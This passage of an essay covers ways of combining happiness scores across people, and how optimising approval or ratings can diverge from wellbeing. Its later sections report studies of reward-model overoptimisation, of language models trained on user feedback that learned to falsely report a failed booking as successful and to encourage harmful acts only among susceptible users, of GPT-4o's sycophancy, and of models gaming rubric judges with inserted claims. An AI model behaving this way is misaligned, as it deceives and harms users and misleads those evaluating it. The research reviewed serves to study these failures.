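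The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down is better in one respect, and he doesn't think this is absurd. The objection rests on the assumption that nothing can be better in any way unless it is better for someone, which he rejects. He would think it bad, for example, if wicked people were happier than good ones, even if this were bad for nobody. An egalitarian who agrees can still hold that levelling down is almost always worse overall, because equality is only one of the things that matter.

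Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, gains to the fourth person matter because a life at 1 is bad, and they would matter even if nobody else existed. Lowering someone from 9 to 1 is then only a loss, so the view gives no reason to level down. Atkinson's family of rules expresses this view when α is above 0.

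But priority seems odd when only one person is involved. Suppose Ann lives alone and can have either 4.5 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 1, which averages 5. She doesn't mind risk and wants the gamble. With α = 0.5, the certain option is worth √4.5 ≈ 2.12 and the gamble is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the rule ranks the certain option higher, even though no one else has a claim to weigh against Ann's. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve made this objection in 2009 and concluded that the separateness of people matters, so a trade-off between Ann's possible futures differs from one between Ann and Ben.

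Another view is that only a floor matters. *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing* favours counting how many people are above a minimum, and approvingly quotes the idea that keeping everyone from falling below a certain level matters more than dispersion. With the floor at 5, this rule selects P, which leaves no one below it. But a system that maximised the number of people above the floor would raise one person from 4.9 to 5 rather than a hundred people from 1 to 4.

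### What people choose when asked

Philosophers haven't settled the matter, so some economists have asked the public. Layard and Oparina surveyed 2,068 British adults in August 2025. They set the importance of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked people to rate each higher step from 0 to 100. These were the median answers:

| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
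|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

This differs from the Treasury's wellbeing-years, which count every one-point step equally. Layard and Oparina compare two policies that cost the same. The first moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and the second moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Counting points favours the second policy, but the median weights favour the first, by 100,000 to 75,000.

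Plan Q still comes out ahead of plan P under the same weights. Each of the three people who go from 6 to 9 gains 69 + 60 + 50 = 179, for a total of 537. The fourth person falls from 6 to 1, and loses 72 + 80 + 83 + 100 = 335 in going from 6 to 2. The survey didn't cover the last step, from 2 to 1, but P would come out ahead only if that step were worth more than 202, about twice as much as the step above it. Q also comes out ahead under the formula. With Layard and Oparina's median estimate of 0.48 for α, Q is as good as everyone scoring 6.29, compared with 6 under P.

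People showed much stronger aversion to inequality when asked a different sort of question. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 British adults to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. The outcomes were descriptions of lives, such as one with a dull job and only occasional time with family, a life people typically rated 6. In some questions the respondent was a patient choosing a treatment. In others they were a policymaker choosing between the same life for everyone and a policy that would help some people and harm others, with the respondent among those affected. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and was lowered in stages, to as little as one in a million, until the respondent accepted the risk.

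When choosing as a policymaker, the median respondent treated a fall from about 6 to 4 as roughly six times as important as a rise from 6 to 8. By that standard, the first two points that the fourth person loses under plan Q outweigh everything the other three gain. Cooper and colleagues also calculated the score that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution, whose mean was 7.45. This score ranged from 5.69 to 6.99, depending on whether they used the policy choices or the personal ones and how they combined respondents. People tend to overweight very small probabilities, and correcting for this with typical figures from earlier research narrowed the gap between this score and the mean to between 0.30 and 0.74 points.

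Layard and Oparina compared the two surveys. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth over 50 in their own survey but only about 2 to 12 in the one by Cooper and colleagues. They note a similar pattern in research on income, where lotteries and comparisons of whole societies suggest more aversion to inequality than direct questions about redistribution do. It is therefore hard to treat the public's α as a fixed quantity that a survey could measure.

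Confusion may explain some of the difference. Of Layard and Oparina's respondents, 21% said the questions made no sense to them, and these people tended to give every step the same importance, so their α was about zero. Among those for whom the questions made complete sense, it was 0.61. On the other hand, the dial stopped at 100, the value already fixed for the lowest step, so nobody could rate a later step higher. This may have led respondents to think the importance was supposed to fall.

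Answers also varied with people's own life scores and incomes. Respondents who scored their lives 10 had an α of 0.14, while those who scored them 3 or 4 had an α of 0.57. People with high incomes were more averse to inequality than those with low incomes. Cooper and colleagues found no relationship between aversion to inequality and political views, which is surprising given how much parties disagree about redistributing money.

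Turning such survey answers into policy requires a rule for combining them, so a survey can't remove the need for one. Devlin et al. (2017), in *Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences*, discuss the same problem in health economics, where the mean gives the average of people's values and the median gives the values of the average person. Using means instead of medians on Layard and Oparina's data gives an estimate for α of 0.62, close to the point where P and Q tie. Dewitt, Davis and colleagues (2017) argue in *An Approach to Reconciling Competing Ethical Principles in Aggregating Heterogeneous Health Preferences* that each way of combining preferences embodies different ethical principles.

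### A curved scale or a dislike of inequality

Layard and Oparina interpret their α as aversion to inequality. But like the earlier use of logarithms, α could also reflect a belief that steps near the bottom of the scale are larger than steps near the top, since the survey told respondents to decide for themselves what each level represents.

Suppose one official believes that satisfaction is the square root of the survey score, and adds up satisfaction. A colleague believes that satisfaction equals the score, but adds up its square roots because she gives priority to people who are worse off. Both get an average of 2.45 for P and 2.5 for Q, and they will agree about every other pair of plans too. In symbols, both add up g(h(s)), where h turns a score s into an amount of satisfaction and g turns satisfaction into moral importance. If we know only the order of the scores, h could be any increasing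 function, so any curve in the combined function could come entirely from h, entirely from g or partly from each.

Economists who study income usually attribute the whole curve to h. Layard and Oparina point out that these economists assume an extra pound brings a rich person less happiness than it brings a poor person, and then add up happiness as Bentham did. For life satisfaction, Layard and Oparina assume that h is a straight line. If the steps near the bottom of the scale are larger than those near the top, some of what they measure as a moral view comes from the scale itself.

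The gambles can help separate the effect of a curved scale from a belief in equality. A curved scale would affect people's choices about their own risks as much as their choices about others, because both involved the same lives. Cooper and colleagues found that 79% of respondents were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality, and that 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. A curved scale can't explain that difference. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it could have causes other than a belief in equality, since people may be more careful when they gamble with other people's lives or may be unsure what others would want.

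### Measuring the spread

A rule that penalises spread also needs a reliable measure of it, and a scale with a minimum and a maximum distorts the variance. On a scale from 0 to 10, the square of a score x is at most 10x, so the average of the squares is at most 10 times the mean, m. The variance is the average of the squares minus m², so it is at most m(10 − m). This limit is 25 when the mean is 5, but only 9 when the mean is 9. A country whose average approaches 10 will therefore look more equal, even if people's satisfaction still varies above the highest level the scale can record.

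Some measures, such as the Gini coefficient, depend on the mean even more directly. The Gini coefficient is commonly used for income inequality and divides the typical gap between people by the mean. This makes sense for income, which has a true zero. In *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?*, Barrington-Leigh (2026) rejects it for survey scores, because raising everyone's score by the same amount lowers the coefficient.

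His main concern is that many people simplify the scale and answer only 0, 5 or 10. If ten people are all equally satisfied at 8 but half of them answer 10, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1. Rounding can also put people in the wrong order, which relabelling the scale cannot fix. For example, someone at 7 who answers 5 will appear less satisfied than someone at 6 who answers 6. Less educated people round more often, so the distortion differs between groups.

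Barrington-Leigh proves that if a share f of people round in this way, the standard deviation can be wrong by up to 2√f. If 20% to 40% of people round, the error could be as large as 0.9 to 1.3 points. The actual errors seem to be much smaller. He fitted a model to answers from 300,137 people in the Gallup World Poll to estimate how they would have answered using the full scale. Rounding raised the standard deviation in 133 of 135 countries, typically by 0.09 points. The largest increase was in Jamaica, from 2.50 to 2.76. With λ at 1/12, rounding would lower Jamaica's score under the variance rule by the equivalent of about 0.11 points of average happiness, and Britain's by almost nothing.

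Ranking countries by standard deviation gave nearly the same order before and after the correction. Measures that use only the order of the answers did worse, even though economists designed some of them to avoid assuming equal steps between answers. The ranking by the share of people who don't give the most common answer was almost unrelated to the corrected ranking, because rounding often changes which answer is most common. Barrington-Leigh's correction also assumes equal steps, along with a bell curve of underlying satisfaction, so the exact figures depend on his model.

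How happiness is measured also affects the evidence that inequality makes people less happy on average. Goff, Helliwell and Mayraz reported in 2018 that countries with a larger standard deviation of life satisfaction have a lower mean, even at similar incomes. In Barrington-Leigh's data, a standard deviation one point larger goes with a mean 0.90 points lower. This difference falls to 0.82 after correcting for rounding, and to 0.43 after also removing the effect of the scale's ends. He cites a 2023 study by Grimes, Jenkins and Tranquilli in which the relationship disappeared once they allowed for fixed differences between countries and between survey waves. These results give weak support for penalising spread on the ground that it lowers everyone's happiness.

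Even an accurate mean and variance don't fully describe how happiness is distributed. Scores of 7, 7, 7, 3 and scores of 5, 5, 5, 9 both have a mean of 6 and a variance of 3, so the variance rule can't distinguish them at any λ. Yet one person is far below the rest in the first group and far above the rest in the second. If scores followed a bell curve, the mean and variance would describe them completely. But Panasiuk, McCanny and Cheung (2025), whose results Barrington-Leigh reports, found that life satisfaction departs from a bell curve in each of 148 countries.

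Hon (2023), writing for Cheung's research group in *Wellbeing Distributions*, recommends publishing the full distribution of scores so that people and their representatives can decide which features matter. Barrington-Leigh agrees, and compares countries by checking whether one has a smaller share of people at or below every point on the scale. After his correction, this test ranks 67% of country pairs. Readers can accept that the remaining third are unranked, but an objective function has to rank every pair.

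### Variance penalties in systems that act over time

The variance rule is also harder to apply when an AI system makes a series of decisions. Designers usually have such a system maximise the expected total of its rewards. The best way to continue from any situation then doesn't depend on how the system got there, so it can plan by working backwards from the last step. This method can fail if designers penalise the variance of the total, because the best choice may then depend on earlier events.

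Suppose an assistant looks after Ann for two days. On Monday her happiness is 0 or 4 with equal probability, whatever the assistant does. On Tuesday the assistant can make it either 3 or 1.

| Tuesday plan | Total after a bad Monday | Total after a good Monday | Mean | Variance | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 after a bad Monday, 1 after a good one | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

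The rule favours spoiling Ann's Tuesday if her Monday went well. Once Tuesday arrives, there is no uncertainty left, and an assistant applying the same rule afresh would choose 3. The assistant must either stick to a plan it would no longer choose or give up the score it was aiming for.

Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis showed in 2011 that a system that weighs the mean against the variance may do better if it remembers its past or chooses partly at random, neither of which it needs when it only maximises an expected total. They also proved that finding the plan with the highest mean within a limit on the variance is NP-hard in some cases, so no one knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

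A designer can avoid the worst of this by giving each total a value that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as its square root. The assistant would then never prefer a smaller total, and it could plan backwards as long as it kept track of the running total. But this makes the assistant cautious about Ann's risks, and she may not share that caution, as the gamble she wanted shows.

### Reward models and people who disagree

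Systems trained on human approval have to deal with differences between people. Developers usually show raters pairs of replies and fit one reward model to all their choices. In the standard method, if a share p of raters prefers one reply to another, the model learns a reward difference of ln(p/(1 − p)) between them.

If the four people in the running example voted between P and Q, three would choose Q and one would choose P. The reward model would score Q higher than P by ln 3, or about 1.1. It would learn the same difference if Q gave the first three people 6.1 each and the fourth person 0, even though Q's mean would then be only 4.6. The votes record how many people prefer each plan but not how much each person would gain or lose. A system trained this way ignores the spread and may also fail to maximise average happiness.

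Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, the standard method in effect ranks replies by how often they beat other replies. They proposed learning a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number, which reveals disagreement and lets a designer choose replies that few people would rate very badly. In 2025 Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved that the average satisfaction achieved by the standard method can fall short of the best achievable average by an unlimited amount in the worst case, depending on which pairs of replies the raters saw.

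MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to protect minorities. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, learns a separate reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that it improved the minority's results by over 33% in tests without making the majority worse off.

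The method has the drawbacks of the minimum rule, and it also depends on where each group's zero is set. Suppose the majority's rewards for two replies are 3 and 1, and the minority's are 0 and 2. The lowest reward is 0 for the first reply and 1 for the second, so the method picks the second. Adding 5 to both of the minority's rewards wouldn't change the minority's choices, which depend only on the difference between rewards, but the lowest rewards would become 3 and 1, and the method would pick the first. Designers can't tell from comparisons alone which group is worse off, so they have to get that judgement from another source.

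Cooper and colleagues found in their survey that people are more cautious with others' lives than with their own, so they think AI systems that decide for large populations should be more cautious too. It is unclear how much more cautious these systems should be, because some of the caution measured in the survey may come from overweighting tiny probabilities, and a system that copied it would also copy that mistake. They also recommend that no system that needs such calculations operate without human supervision.

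## What happens when measures of satisfaction are optimised

Once someone has chosen a measure of happiness and a rule for combining people's scores, a government, a company or an AI system can try to raise the result. The true goal might rise along with the measure, level off or fall, and the theorems about proxies don't determine which will happen in a given case. Researchers have studied what happened in public services, on social media and in the training of language models, but hardly any measured happiness. Most compared a rating or an approving click with something else people care about, such as how much students went on to learn, or with the verdict of a stronger judge.

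### Happiness indexes and ratings in public life

A national happiness index could mislead a government even if nobody cheated, according to the economists Dan Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law*, a passage they cut from a longer paper. In a 2012 study of hypothetical choices, people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. Benjamin and colleagues infer that survey questions give the things money buys less weight than people do when they choose.

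This does little harm while the index is only a statistic, because income and the other parts of a good life often improve together. It matters once a government with a fixed budget tries to raise the index. Suppose £1 million spent on income support brings people 100 units of what they want, and the same sum spent on parks brings them 60. If the survey captures only half the benefit of income but all the benefit of parks, income support raises the index by 50 and parks raise it by 60. A government that maximises the index will build the parks, leaving people 40 units worse off than if it had funded income support. Benjamin and colleagues expect similar mistakes with education and foreign aid if people's answers give too little weight to the future or to foreigners.

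Benjamin and colleagues treat choices as the better guide to what people want. Someone who thinks only happiness matters could reply that people overrate income when they choose, and that the survey corrects their mistake. Benjamin and colleagues report that the gap between choices and predicted answers persists in conditions that make other explanations less plausible, but this can't show whether what people want is the right standard. They still want governments to collect happiness data, and they think an index that combines many questions is a promising way to reduce the misweighting.

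The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argue that once a happiness index guides policy, governments have a reason to manipulate it and citizens have a reason to misreport how they feel. For example, a statistics office could leave prisons out of its sample, and people who want a new hospital could claim to be miserable. This is a prediction based on incentives, much like Campbell's worry about opinion surveys.

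Researchers can check students' ratings of their teachers against what the students learn later. The US Air Force Academy assigns students at random to professors in its compulsory courses, gives them all the same exams and then requires them to take more advanced courses. Scott Carrell and James West used the records of more than 10,000 of these students in a 2010 study. Professors whose students did well in the first course tended to get better ratings, but their students went on to do worse in the advanced courses. One explanation is that these professors taught to the exam. The effects were small, and a military academy is an unusual place to study. Nobody varied how hard the professors tried to please their students, so we can't tell what would happen if the academy paid them by their ratings.

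In medicine, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2012 on about 52,000 American adults. The quarter most satisfied with their doctors had drug bills about 9% higher than the least satisfied quarter, and a 26% higher risk of dying in the following years. This could be because some doctors prescribe whatever their patients ask for. It could also be because people in failing health see more of their doctors and may come to value them more. Fenton and colleagues could adjust only for the health problems they observed. A 2013 review by Doyle, Lennox and Bell found that patients' experience of care was mostly better where the care was safer and more effective. The danger of rewarding doctors for satisfaction therefore seems real but unproven, and it may depend on whether patients are asked about clear explanations or about getting a prescription.

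### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies constantly and directly optimise their measures. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. In the company's own tests, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than when they saw the newest tweets first.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether users also preferred what Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in a random order, reporting how each one made them feel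 and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the newest-first feed.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Anxiety the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Sadness the reader felt | +0.09 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
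| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Before collecting the data, Milli and colleagues predicted that the engagement feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since pleasant feelings should bring users back. Happiness rose, but so did anger, sadness and anxiety. All these effects are fairly small. If ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the engagement feed would make its reader happier than a random tweet from the other feed about 53% of the time. A follower of Bentham would want to subtract the extra anger from the extra happiness, but the survey doesn't show how much happiness it takes to offset a given amount of anger.

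The engagement ranking increased the time users spent much more than it improved how well the feed matched what they said they wanted. For political tweets, the match was worse than with no ranking at all. Milli and colleagues then ranked by stated preference, building each person a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed made people happier than the engagement feed did, and less angry, sad and anxious.

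But stated preference is also a proxy. The new feed was less hostile mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, while attacks on that side remained about as common. In a further version, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side, so a small addition to the measure fixed the fault once someone had noticed it.

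The study compares feeds at one moment and can't show how the effects would change if Twitter optimised harder or for longer. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, which people don't do when they scroll. The effects may also fade. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of the ranking on users' hostility to the other side over up to three months. But an engagement ranking rewards people for writing angry tweets, so some of its influence may already be present in the newest-first feed, and the table may therefore understate the ranking's effects.

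### How far a reward model can be pushed

Language models give much clearer evidence on how soon a proxy fails, because researchers can increase the optimisation pressure in steps and measure the result at each one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold model", in place of people. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked how the gold model scored them.

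They optimised in two ways. One was to keep the best of n answers by the small model's score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd),

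where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d = α/2β and is back where it started when d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 147 answers. Keeping the best of 60,000 lowers the score to 0.66, and the whole gain is lost at about 24 million. The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n, the number of answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it held up to n = 60,000.

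Better reward models raised the peak gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, while those trained on more data gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap between the proxy and gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues note that simple measurement error can't explain the fall in the gold score. Neth cites their curves as a more realistic example of what happens in his city that maximises happiness and neglects beauty.

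Later work found the same pattern in training methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging which answers were better.

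Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the problem as picking the best of many independent draws from a bell curve, using only comparisons between pairs:

1. The best of m draws is, on average, at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, and comes close to this when m is large.
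2. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others.
3. However cleverly someone uses the data, the average gain therefore can't exceed about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations.
4. A divergence of K also limits the gain, to √(2K) standard deviations. Optimising much beyond the point where K is about ln M therefore can't bring much more benefit and risks doing harm.

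They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and much smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score kept rising as the data grew, and it rose nearly linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this range, √(ln M) rose by 1.02, from 2.53 to 3.55. Another 500-fold increase in data, to 150 million comparisons, would raise it by only 0.79.

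In this case, optimising a proxy can keep helping if the designers keep collecting data and stop at the right point each time, but equal improvements need ever larger multiples of the data. The exact form of the rule is less certain than the slow growth, because a straight line in ln M fitted nearly as well and sometimes slightly better. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the rule with human judgements, or with training that changes the language model. In all these experiments the "true" score also comes from a model, so the curves show when one model's scores stop agreeing with another's. If the gold model has weaknesses, the harm to people could begin before the peak.

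### Training on users' approval

Companies can collect approval from users more cheaply than from paid raters by counting thumbs-up clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what might happen if companies trained language models on these clicks. Other language models played the users, and the model being trained was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training.

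Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a tool failed when the model tried to book a trip for a user. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because these users rewarded encouragement.

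In reality, many people would rate such advice poorly. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rating it highly, and gave the model background information that hinted at which users these were. The model learned to encourage the 2% and to advise everyone else sensibly.

A simple calculation shows why training would produce this and why a company might not notice. Suppose ordinary users approve of 90% of good advice and 10% of harmful advice, while susceptible users approve of 40% of good advice and 90% of harmful advice.

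| Policy | Average approval with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 89.0% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice only for susceptible users | 90.0% |

The targeted policy wins by only one percentage point. Standard tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as before on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree), and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared.

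Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic. In one setting, users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so with real users.

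A few months later, a milder case affected far more people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

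Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the results of its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later said this was the wrong decision.

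This is good evidence that a version can do well on a measure of approval and still be one its makers soon regret. It is weaker evidence about clicks as a reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't report what each change did separately. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether the new version made anyone less happy. The episode also shows that a company can quickly correct such a failure when the behaviour is obvious to everyone. The targeted behaviour in the experiments by Williams and colleagues would have been much harder to spot.

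In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An automated classifier flagged conversations that might lead a user to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. For example, some users asked what to write to a partner and seemed to send the reply word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and Anthropic stresses that AI's influence in such personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

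Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. They did so much less often than average when they appeared to have acted against their values, and many of these users expressed regret in the same conversation. They did so more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because people who are deceived don't know it.

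Approval thus seems to track harm only when the user notices the harm before rating the conversation. That conclusion is tentative, because the classifier makes mistakes and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone desperate for advice may also be grateful for any answer, in which case the higher ratings reflect that person's situation more than the risky content.

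Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a trained preference model (a kind of reward model) favours the same replies as users. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection, up to the best of 32, changed the share of risky replies little, so this proxy neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

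### Judges that follow a written standard

A click doesn't show why the user approved. A language model can read a whole conversation and judge it by a written standard, so it might recognise flattery that a user enjoys. Williams and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This reduced harm in some settings, but no version of the filter was best overall. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

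In the therapy and political settings, the judge usually recognised harmful replies and removed many of them. The trained model still became harmful because it learned from the borderline replies that remained. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but being able to discuss wellbeing did not stop this model from giving harmful advice.

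Many developers now use the judge's verdict as the reward itself. They write a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each task, and a judge model decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is the share of criteria met, often weighted by importance. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports an early, crude failure in which the model being trained began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high scores. The researchers added two criteria that told the judge to look for such tricks, and report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments.

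*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two faults that are harder to patch. The first is that the training judge accepts an answer as meeting a criterion when better judges would not. The study measured this with three leading models from different developers and found that a stronger training judge reduced the problem substantially but didn't remove it.

The second fault is that an answer can meet the rubric's criteria and still be worse. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but judges who compared the same answers without it preferred those of the model before training. A better judge can't fix this, because the judge is already applying the rubric correctly and the rubric is incomplete. The result closely resembles the theorem in which a system sacrifices whatever its proxy omits, although here the evidence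 for what was lost is the opinion of other language models.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps of training. Both judges graded the same answers to questions of a kind the model hadn't trained on. The training judge's score kept rising, while the stronger judge's score rose, peaked and fell, as the gold score did in 2022. The training judge also wrongly counted more and more criteria as met. The proposed remedy is to vary the rubric during training, so that a fixed template, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, no longer reliably earns a reward.

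The paper argues that the falling curve is a sign of gaming, because bias in the judge would shift the curve by a constant amount rather than bend it. But the effect of bias can change during training. A judge might give long answers lower scores, and if answers got longer as training went on, its scores would fall even if quality didn't. The growing number of wrongly credited criteria is better evidence, though it also depends on the stronger judge being right.

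Judges that reason before giving a score seem to help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a stronger judge rated models trained with these judges more highly than models trained with ordinary ones. But a small model achieved this partly by learning patterns that also fooled stronger judges. A high score from the strongest available judge therefore does not prove that the answers have improved.

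Rewording the criteria a judge applies may help less than one would expect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revised itself to score well with a judge of code quality and began imitating the keywords the judge responded to, though nothing had directed it to them. The developers then tried six versions of the judge on 54 collections of code that experts had labelled. The first version matched the experts' labels 46.3% of the time, and four rounds of rewording the criteria did not improve on this. In the last round, they left the criteria alone and made the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement by 9.3 percentage points, or only five collections. The comparison also did not test the judge against a system searching for its weaknesses.

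Studying such weaknesses is difficult because researchers seldom know in advance what they are. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the judge and tracks how models learn to exploit them during training. It also presents an automated method for detecting this gaming from the models' answers. Planting the biases gives researchers a known answer to check their results against, which the other studies of judges lack. However, a detector that finds planted biases may still miss those nobody has thought of.

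### Separating approval from happiness

The evidence that approval fails as a target is much stronger than the evidence that happiness does. In these studies, only Milli and colleagues asked people how happy something had made them feel, and they asked about single tweets. The evidence on teachers and doctors concerns learning and health. The experiments on reward models and rubrics compare one model's scores with another's, and those on user feedback mostly use simulated people. The ratings of Claude came from real users, but we don't know whether those users later became happier.

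An experiment could measure both approval and happiness. A company could train several versions of an assistant on users' approval, each with more optimisation pressure than the last, and randomly assign volunteers to use one of these versions or the original. The volunteers would report their feelings whenever a phone prompted them, and rate their lives before they began and again several months later. The company would not use these answers in training. If approval is a good proxy for happiness, approval and reported happiness should both rise from each version to the next. If approval kept rising while the reports of feelings peaked and fell, the company would have found the point at which approval stops being a guide to happiness.

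To test happiness itself, the company would need to train a second series of versions on the volunteers' reports of their feelings. It would compare those reports with something that neither kind of training had used, such as how often the volunteers saw their friends, or whether they wanted to keep the assistant after learning exactly how it had influenced them. If feelings improved while friendships declined, the experiment couldn't settle whether the measure had failed, because that depends on whether happiness is all that matters.

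A trial comparing how versions of the assistant affect life satisfaction would have to be large. If life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a version changes the average by 0.1, the company would need about 6,300 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the assistant lowered the scores of a susceptible 2% of people by 2 points each and didn't affect anyone else's, the average would fall by only 0.04, and the company would need about 39,000 people per version. It would be better to identify in advance the people who might be susceptible and examine their results separately.

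Such an experiment might also harm participants, and Williams and colleagues cite ethical problems as one reason they used simulated users. The company would need a rule for stopping early and volunteers who understood the risk. But companies already run part of this experiment when they try a new version on a small group of users and count the approving clicks, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. They could ask some of those users a few months later how their lives were going.
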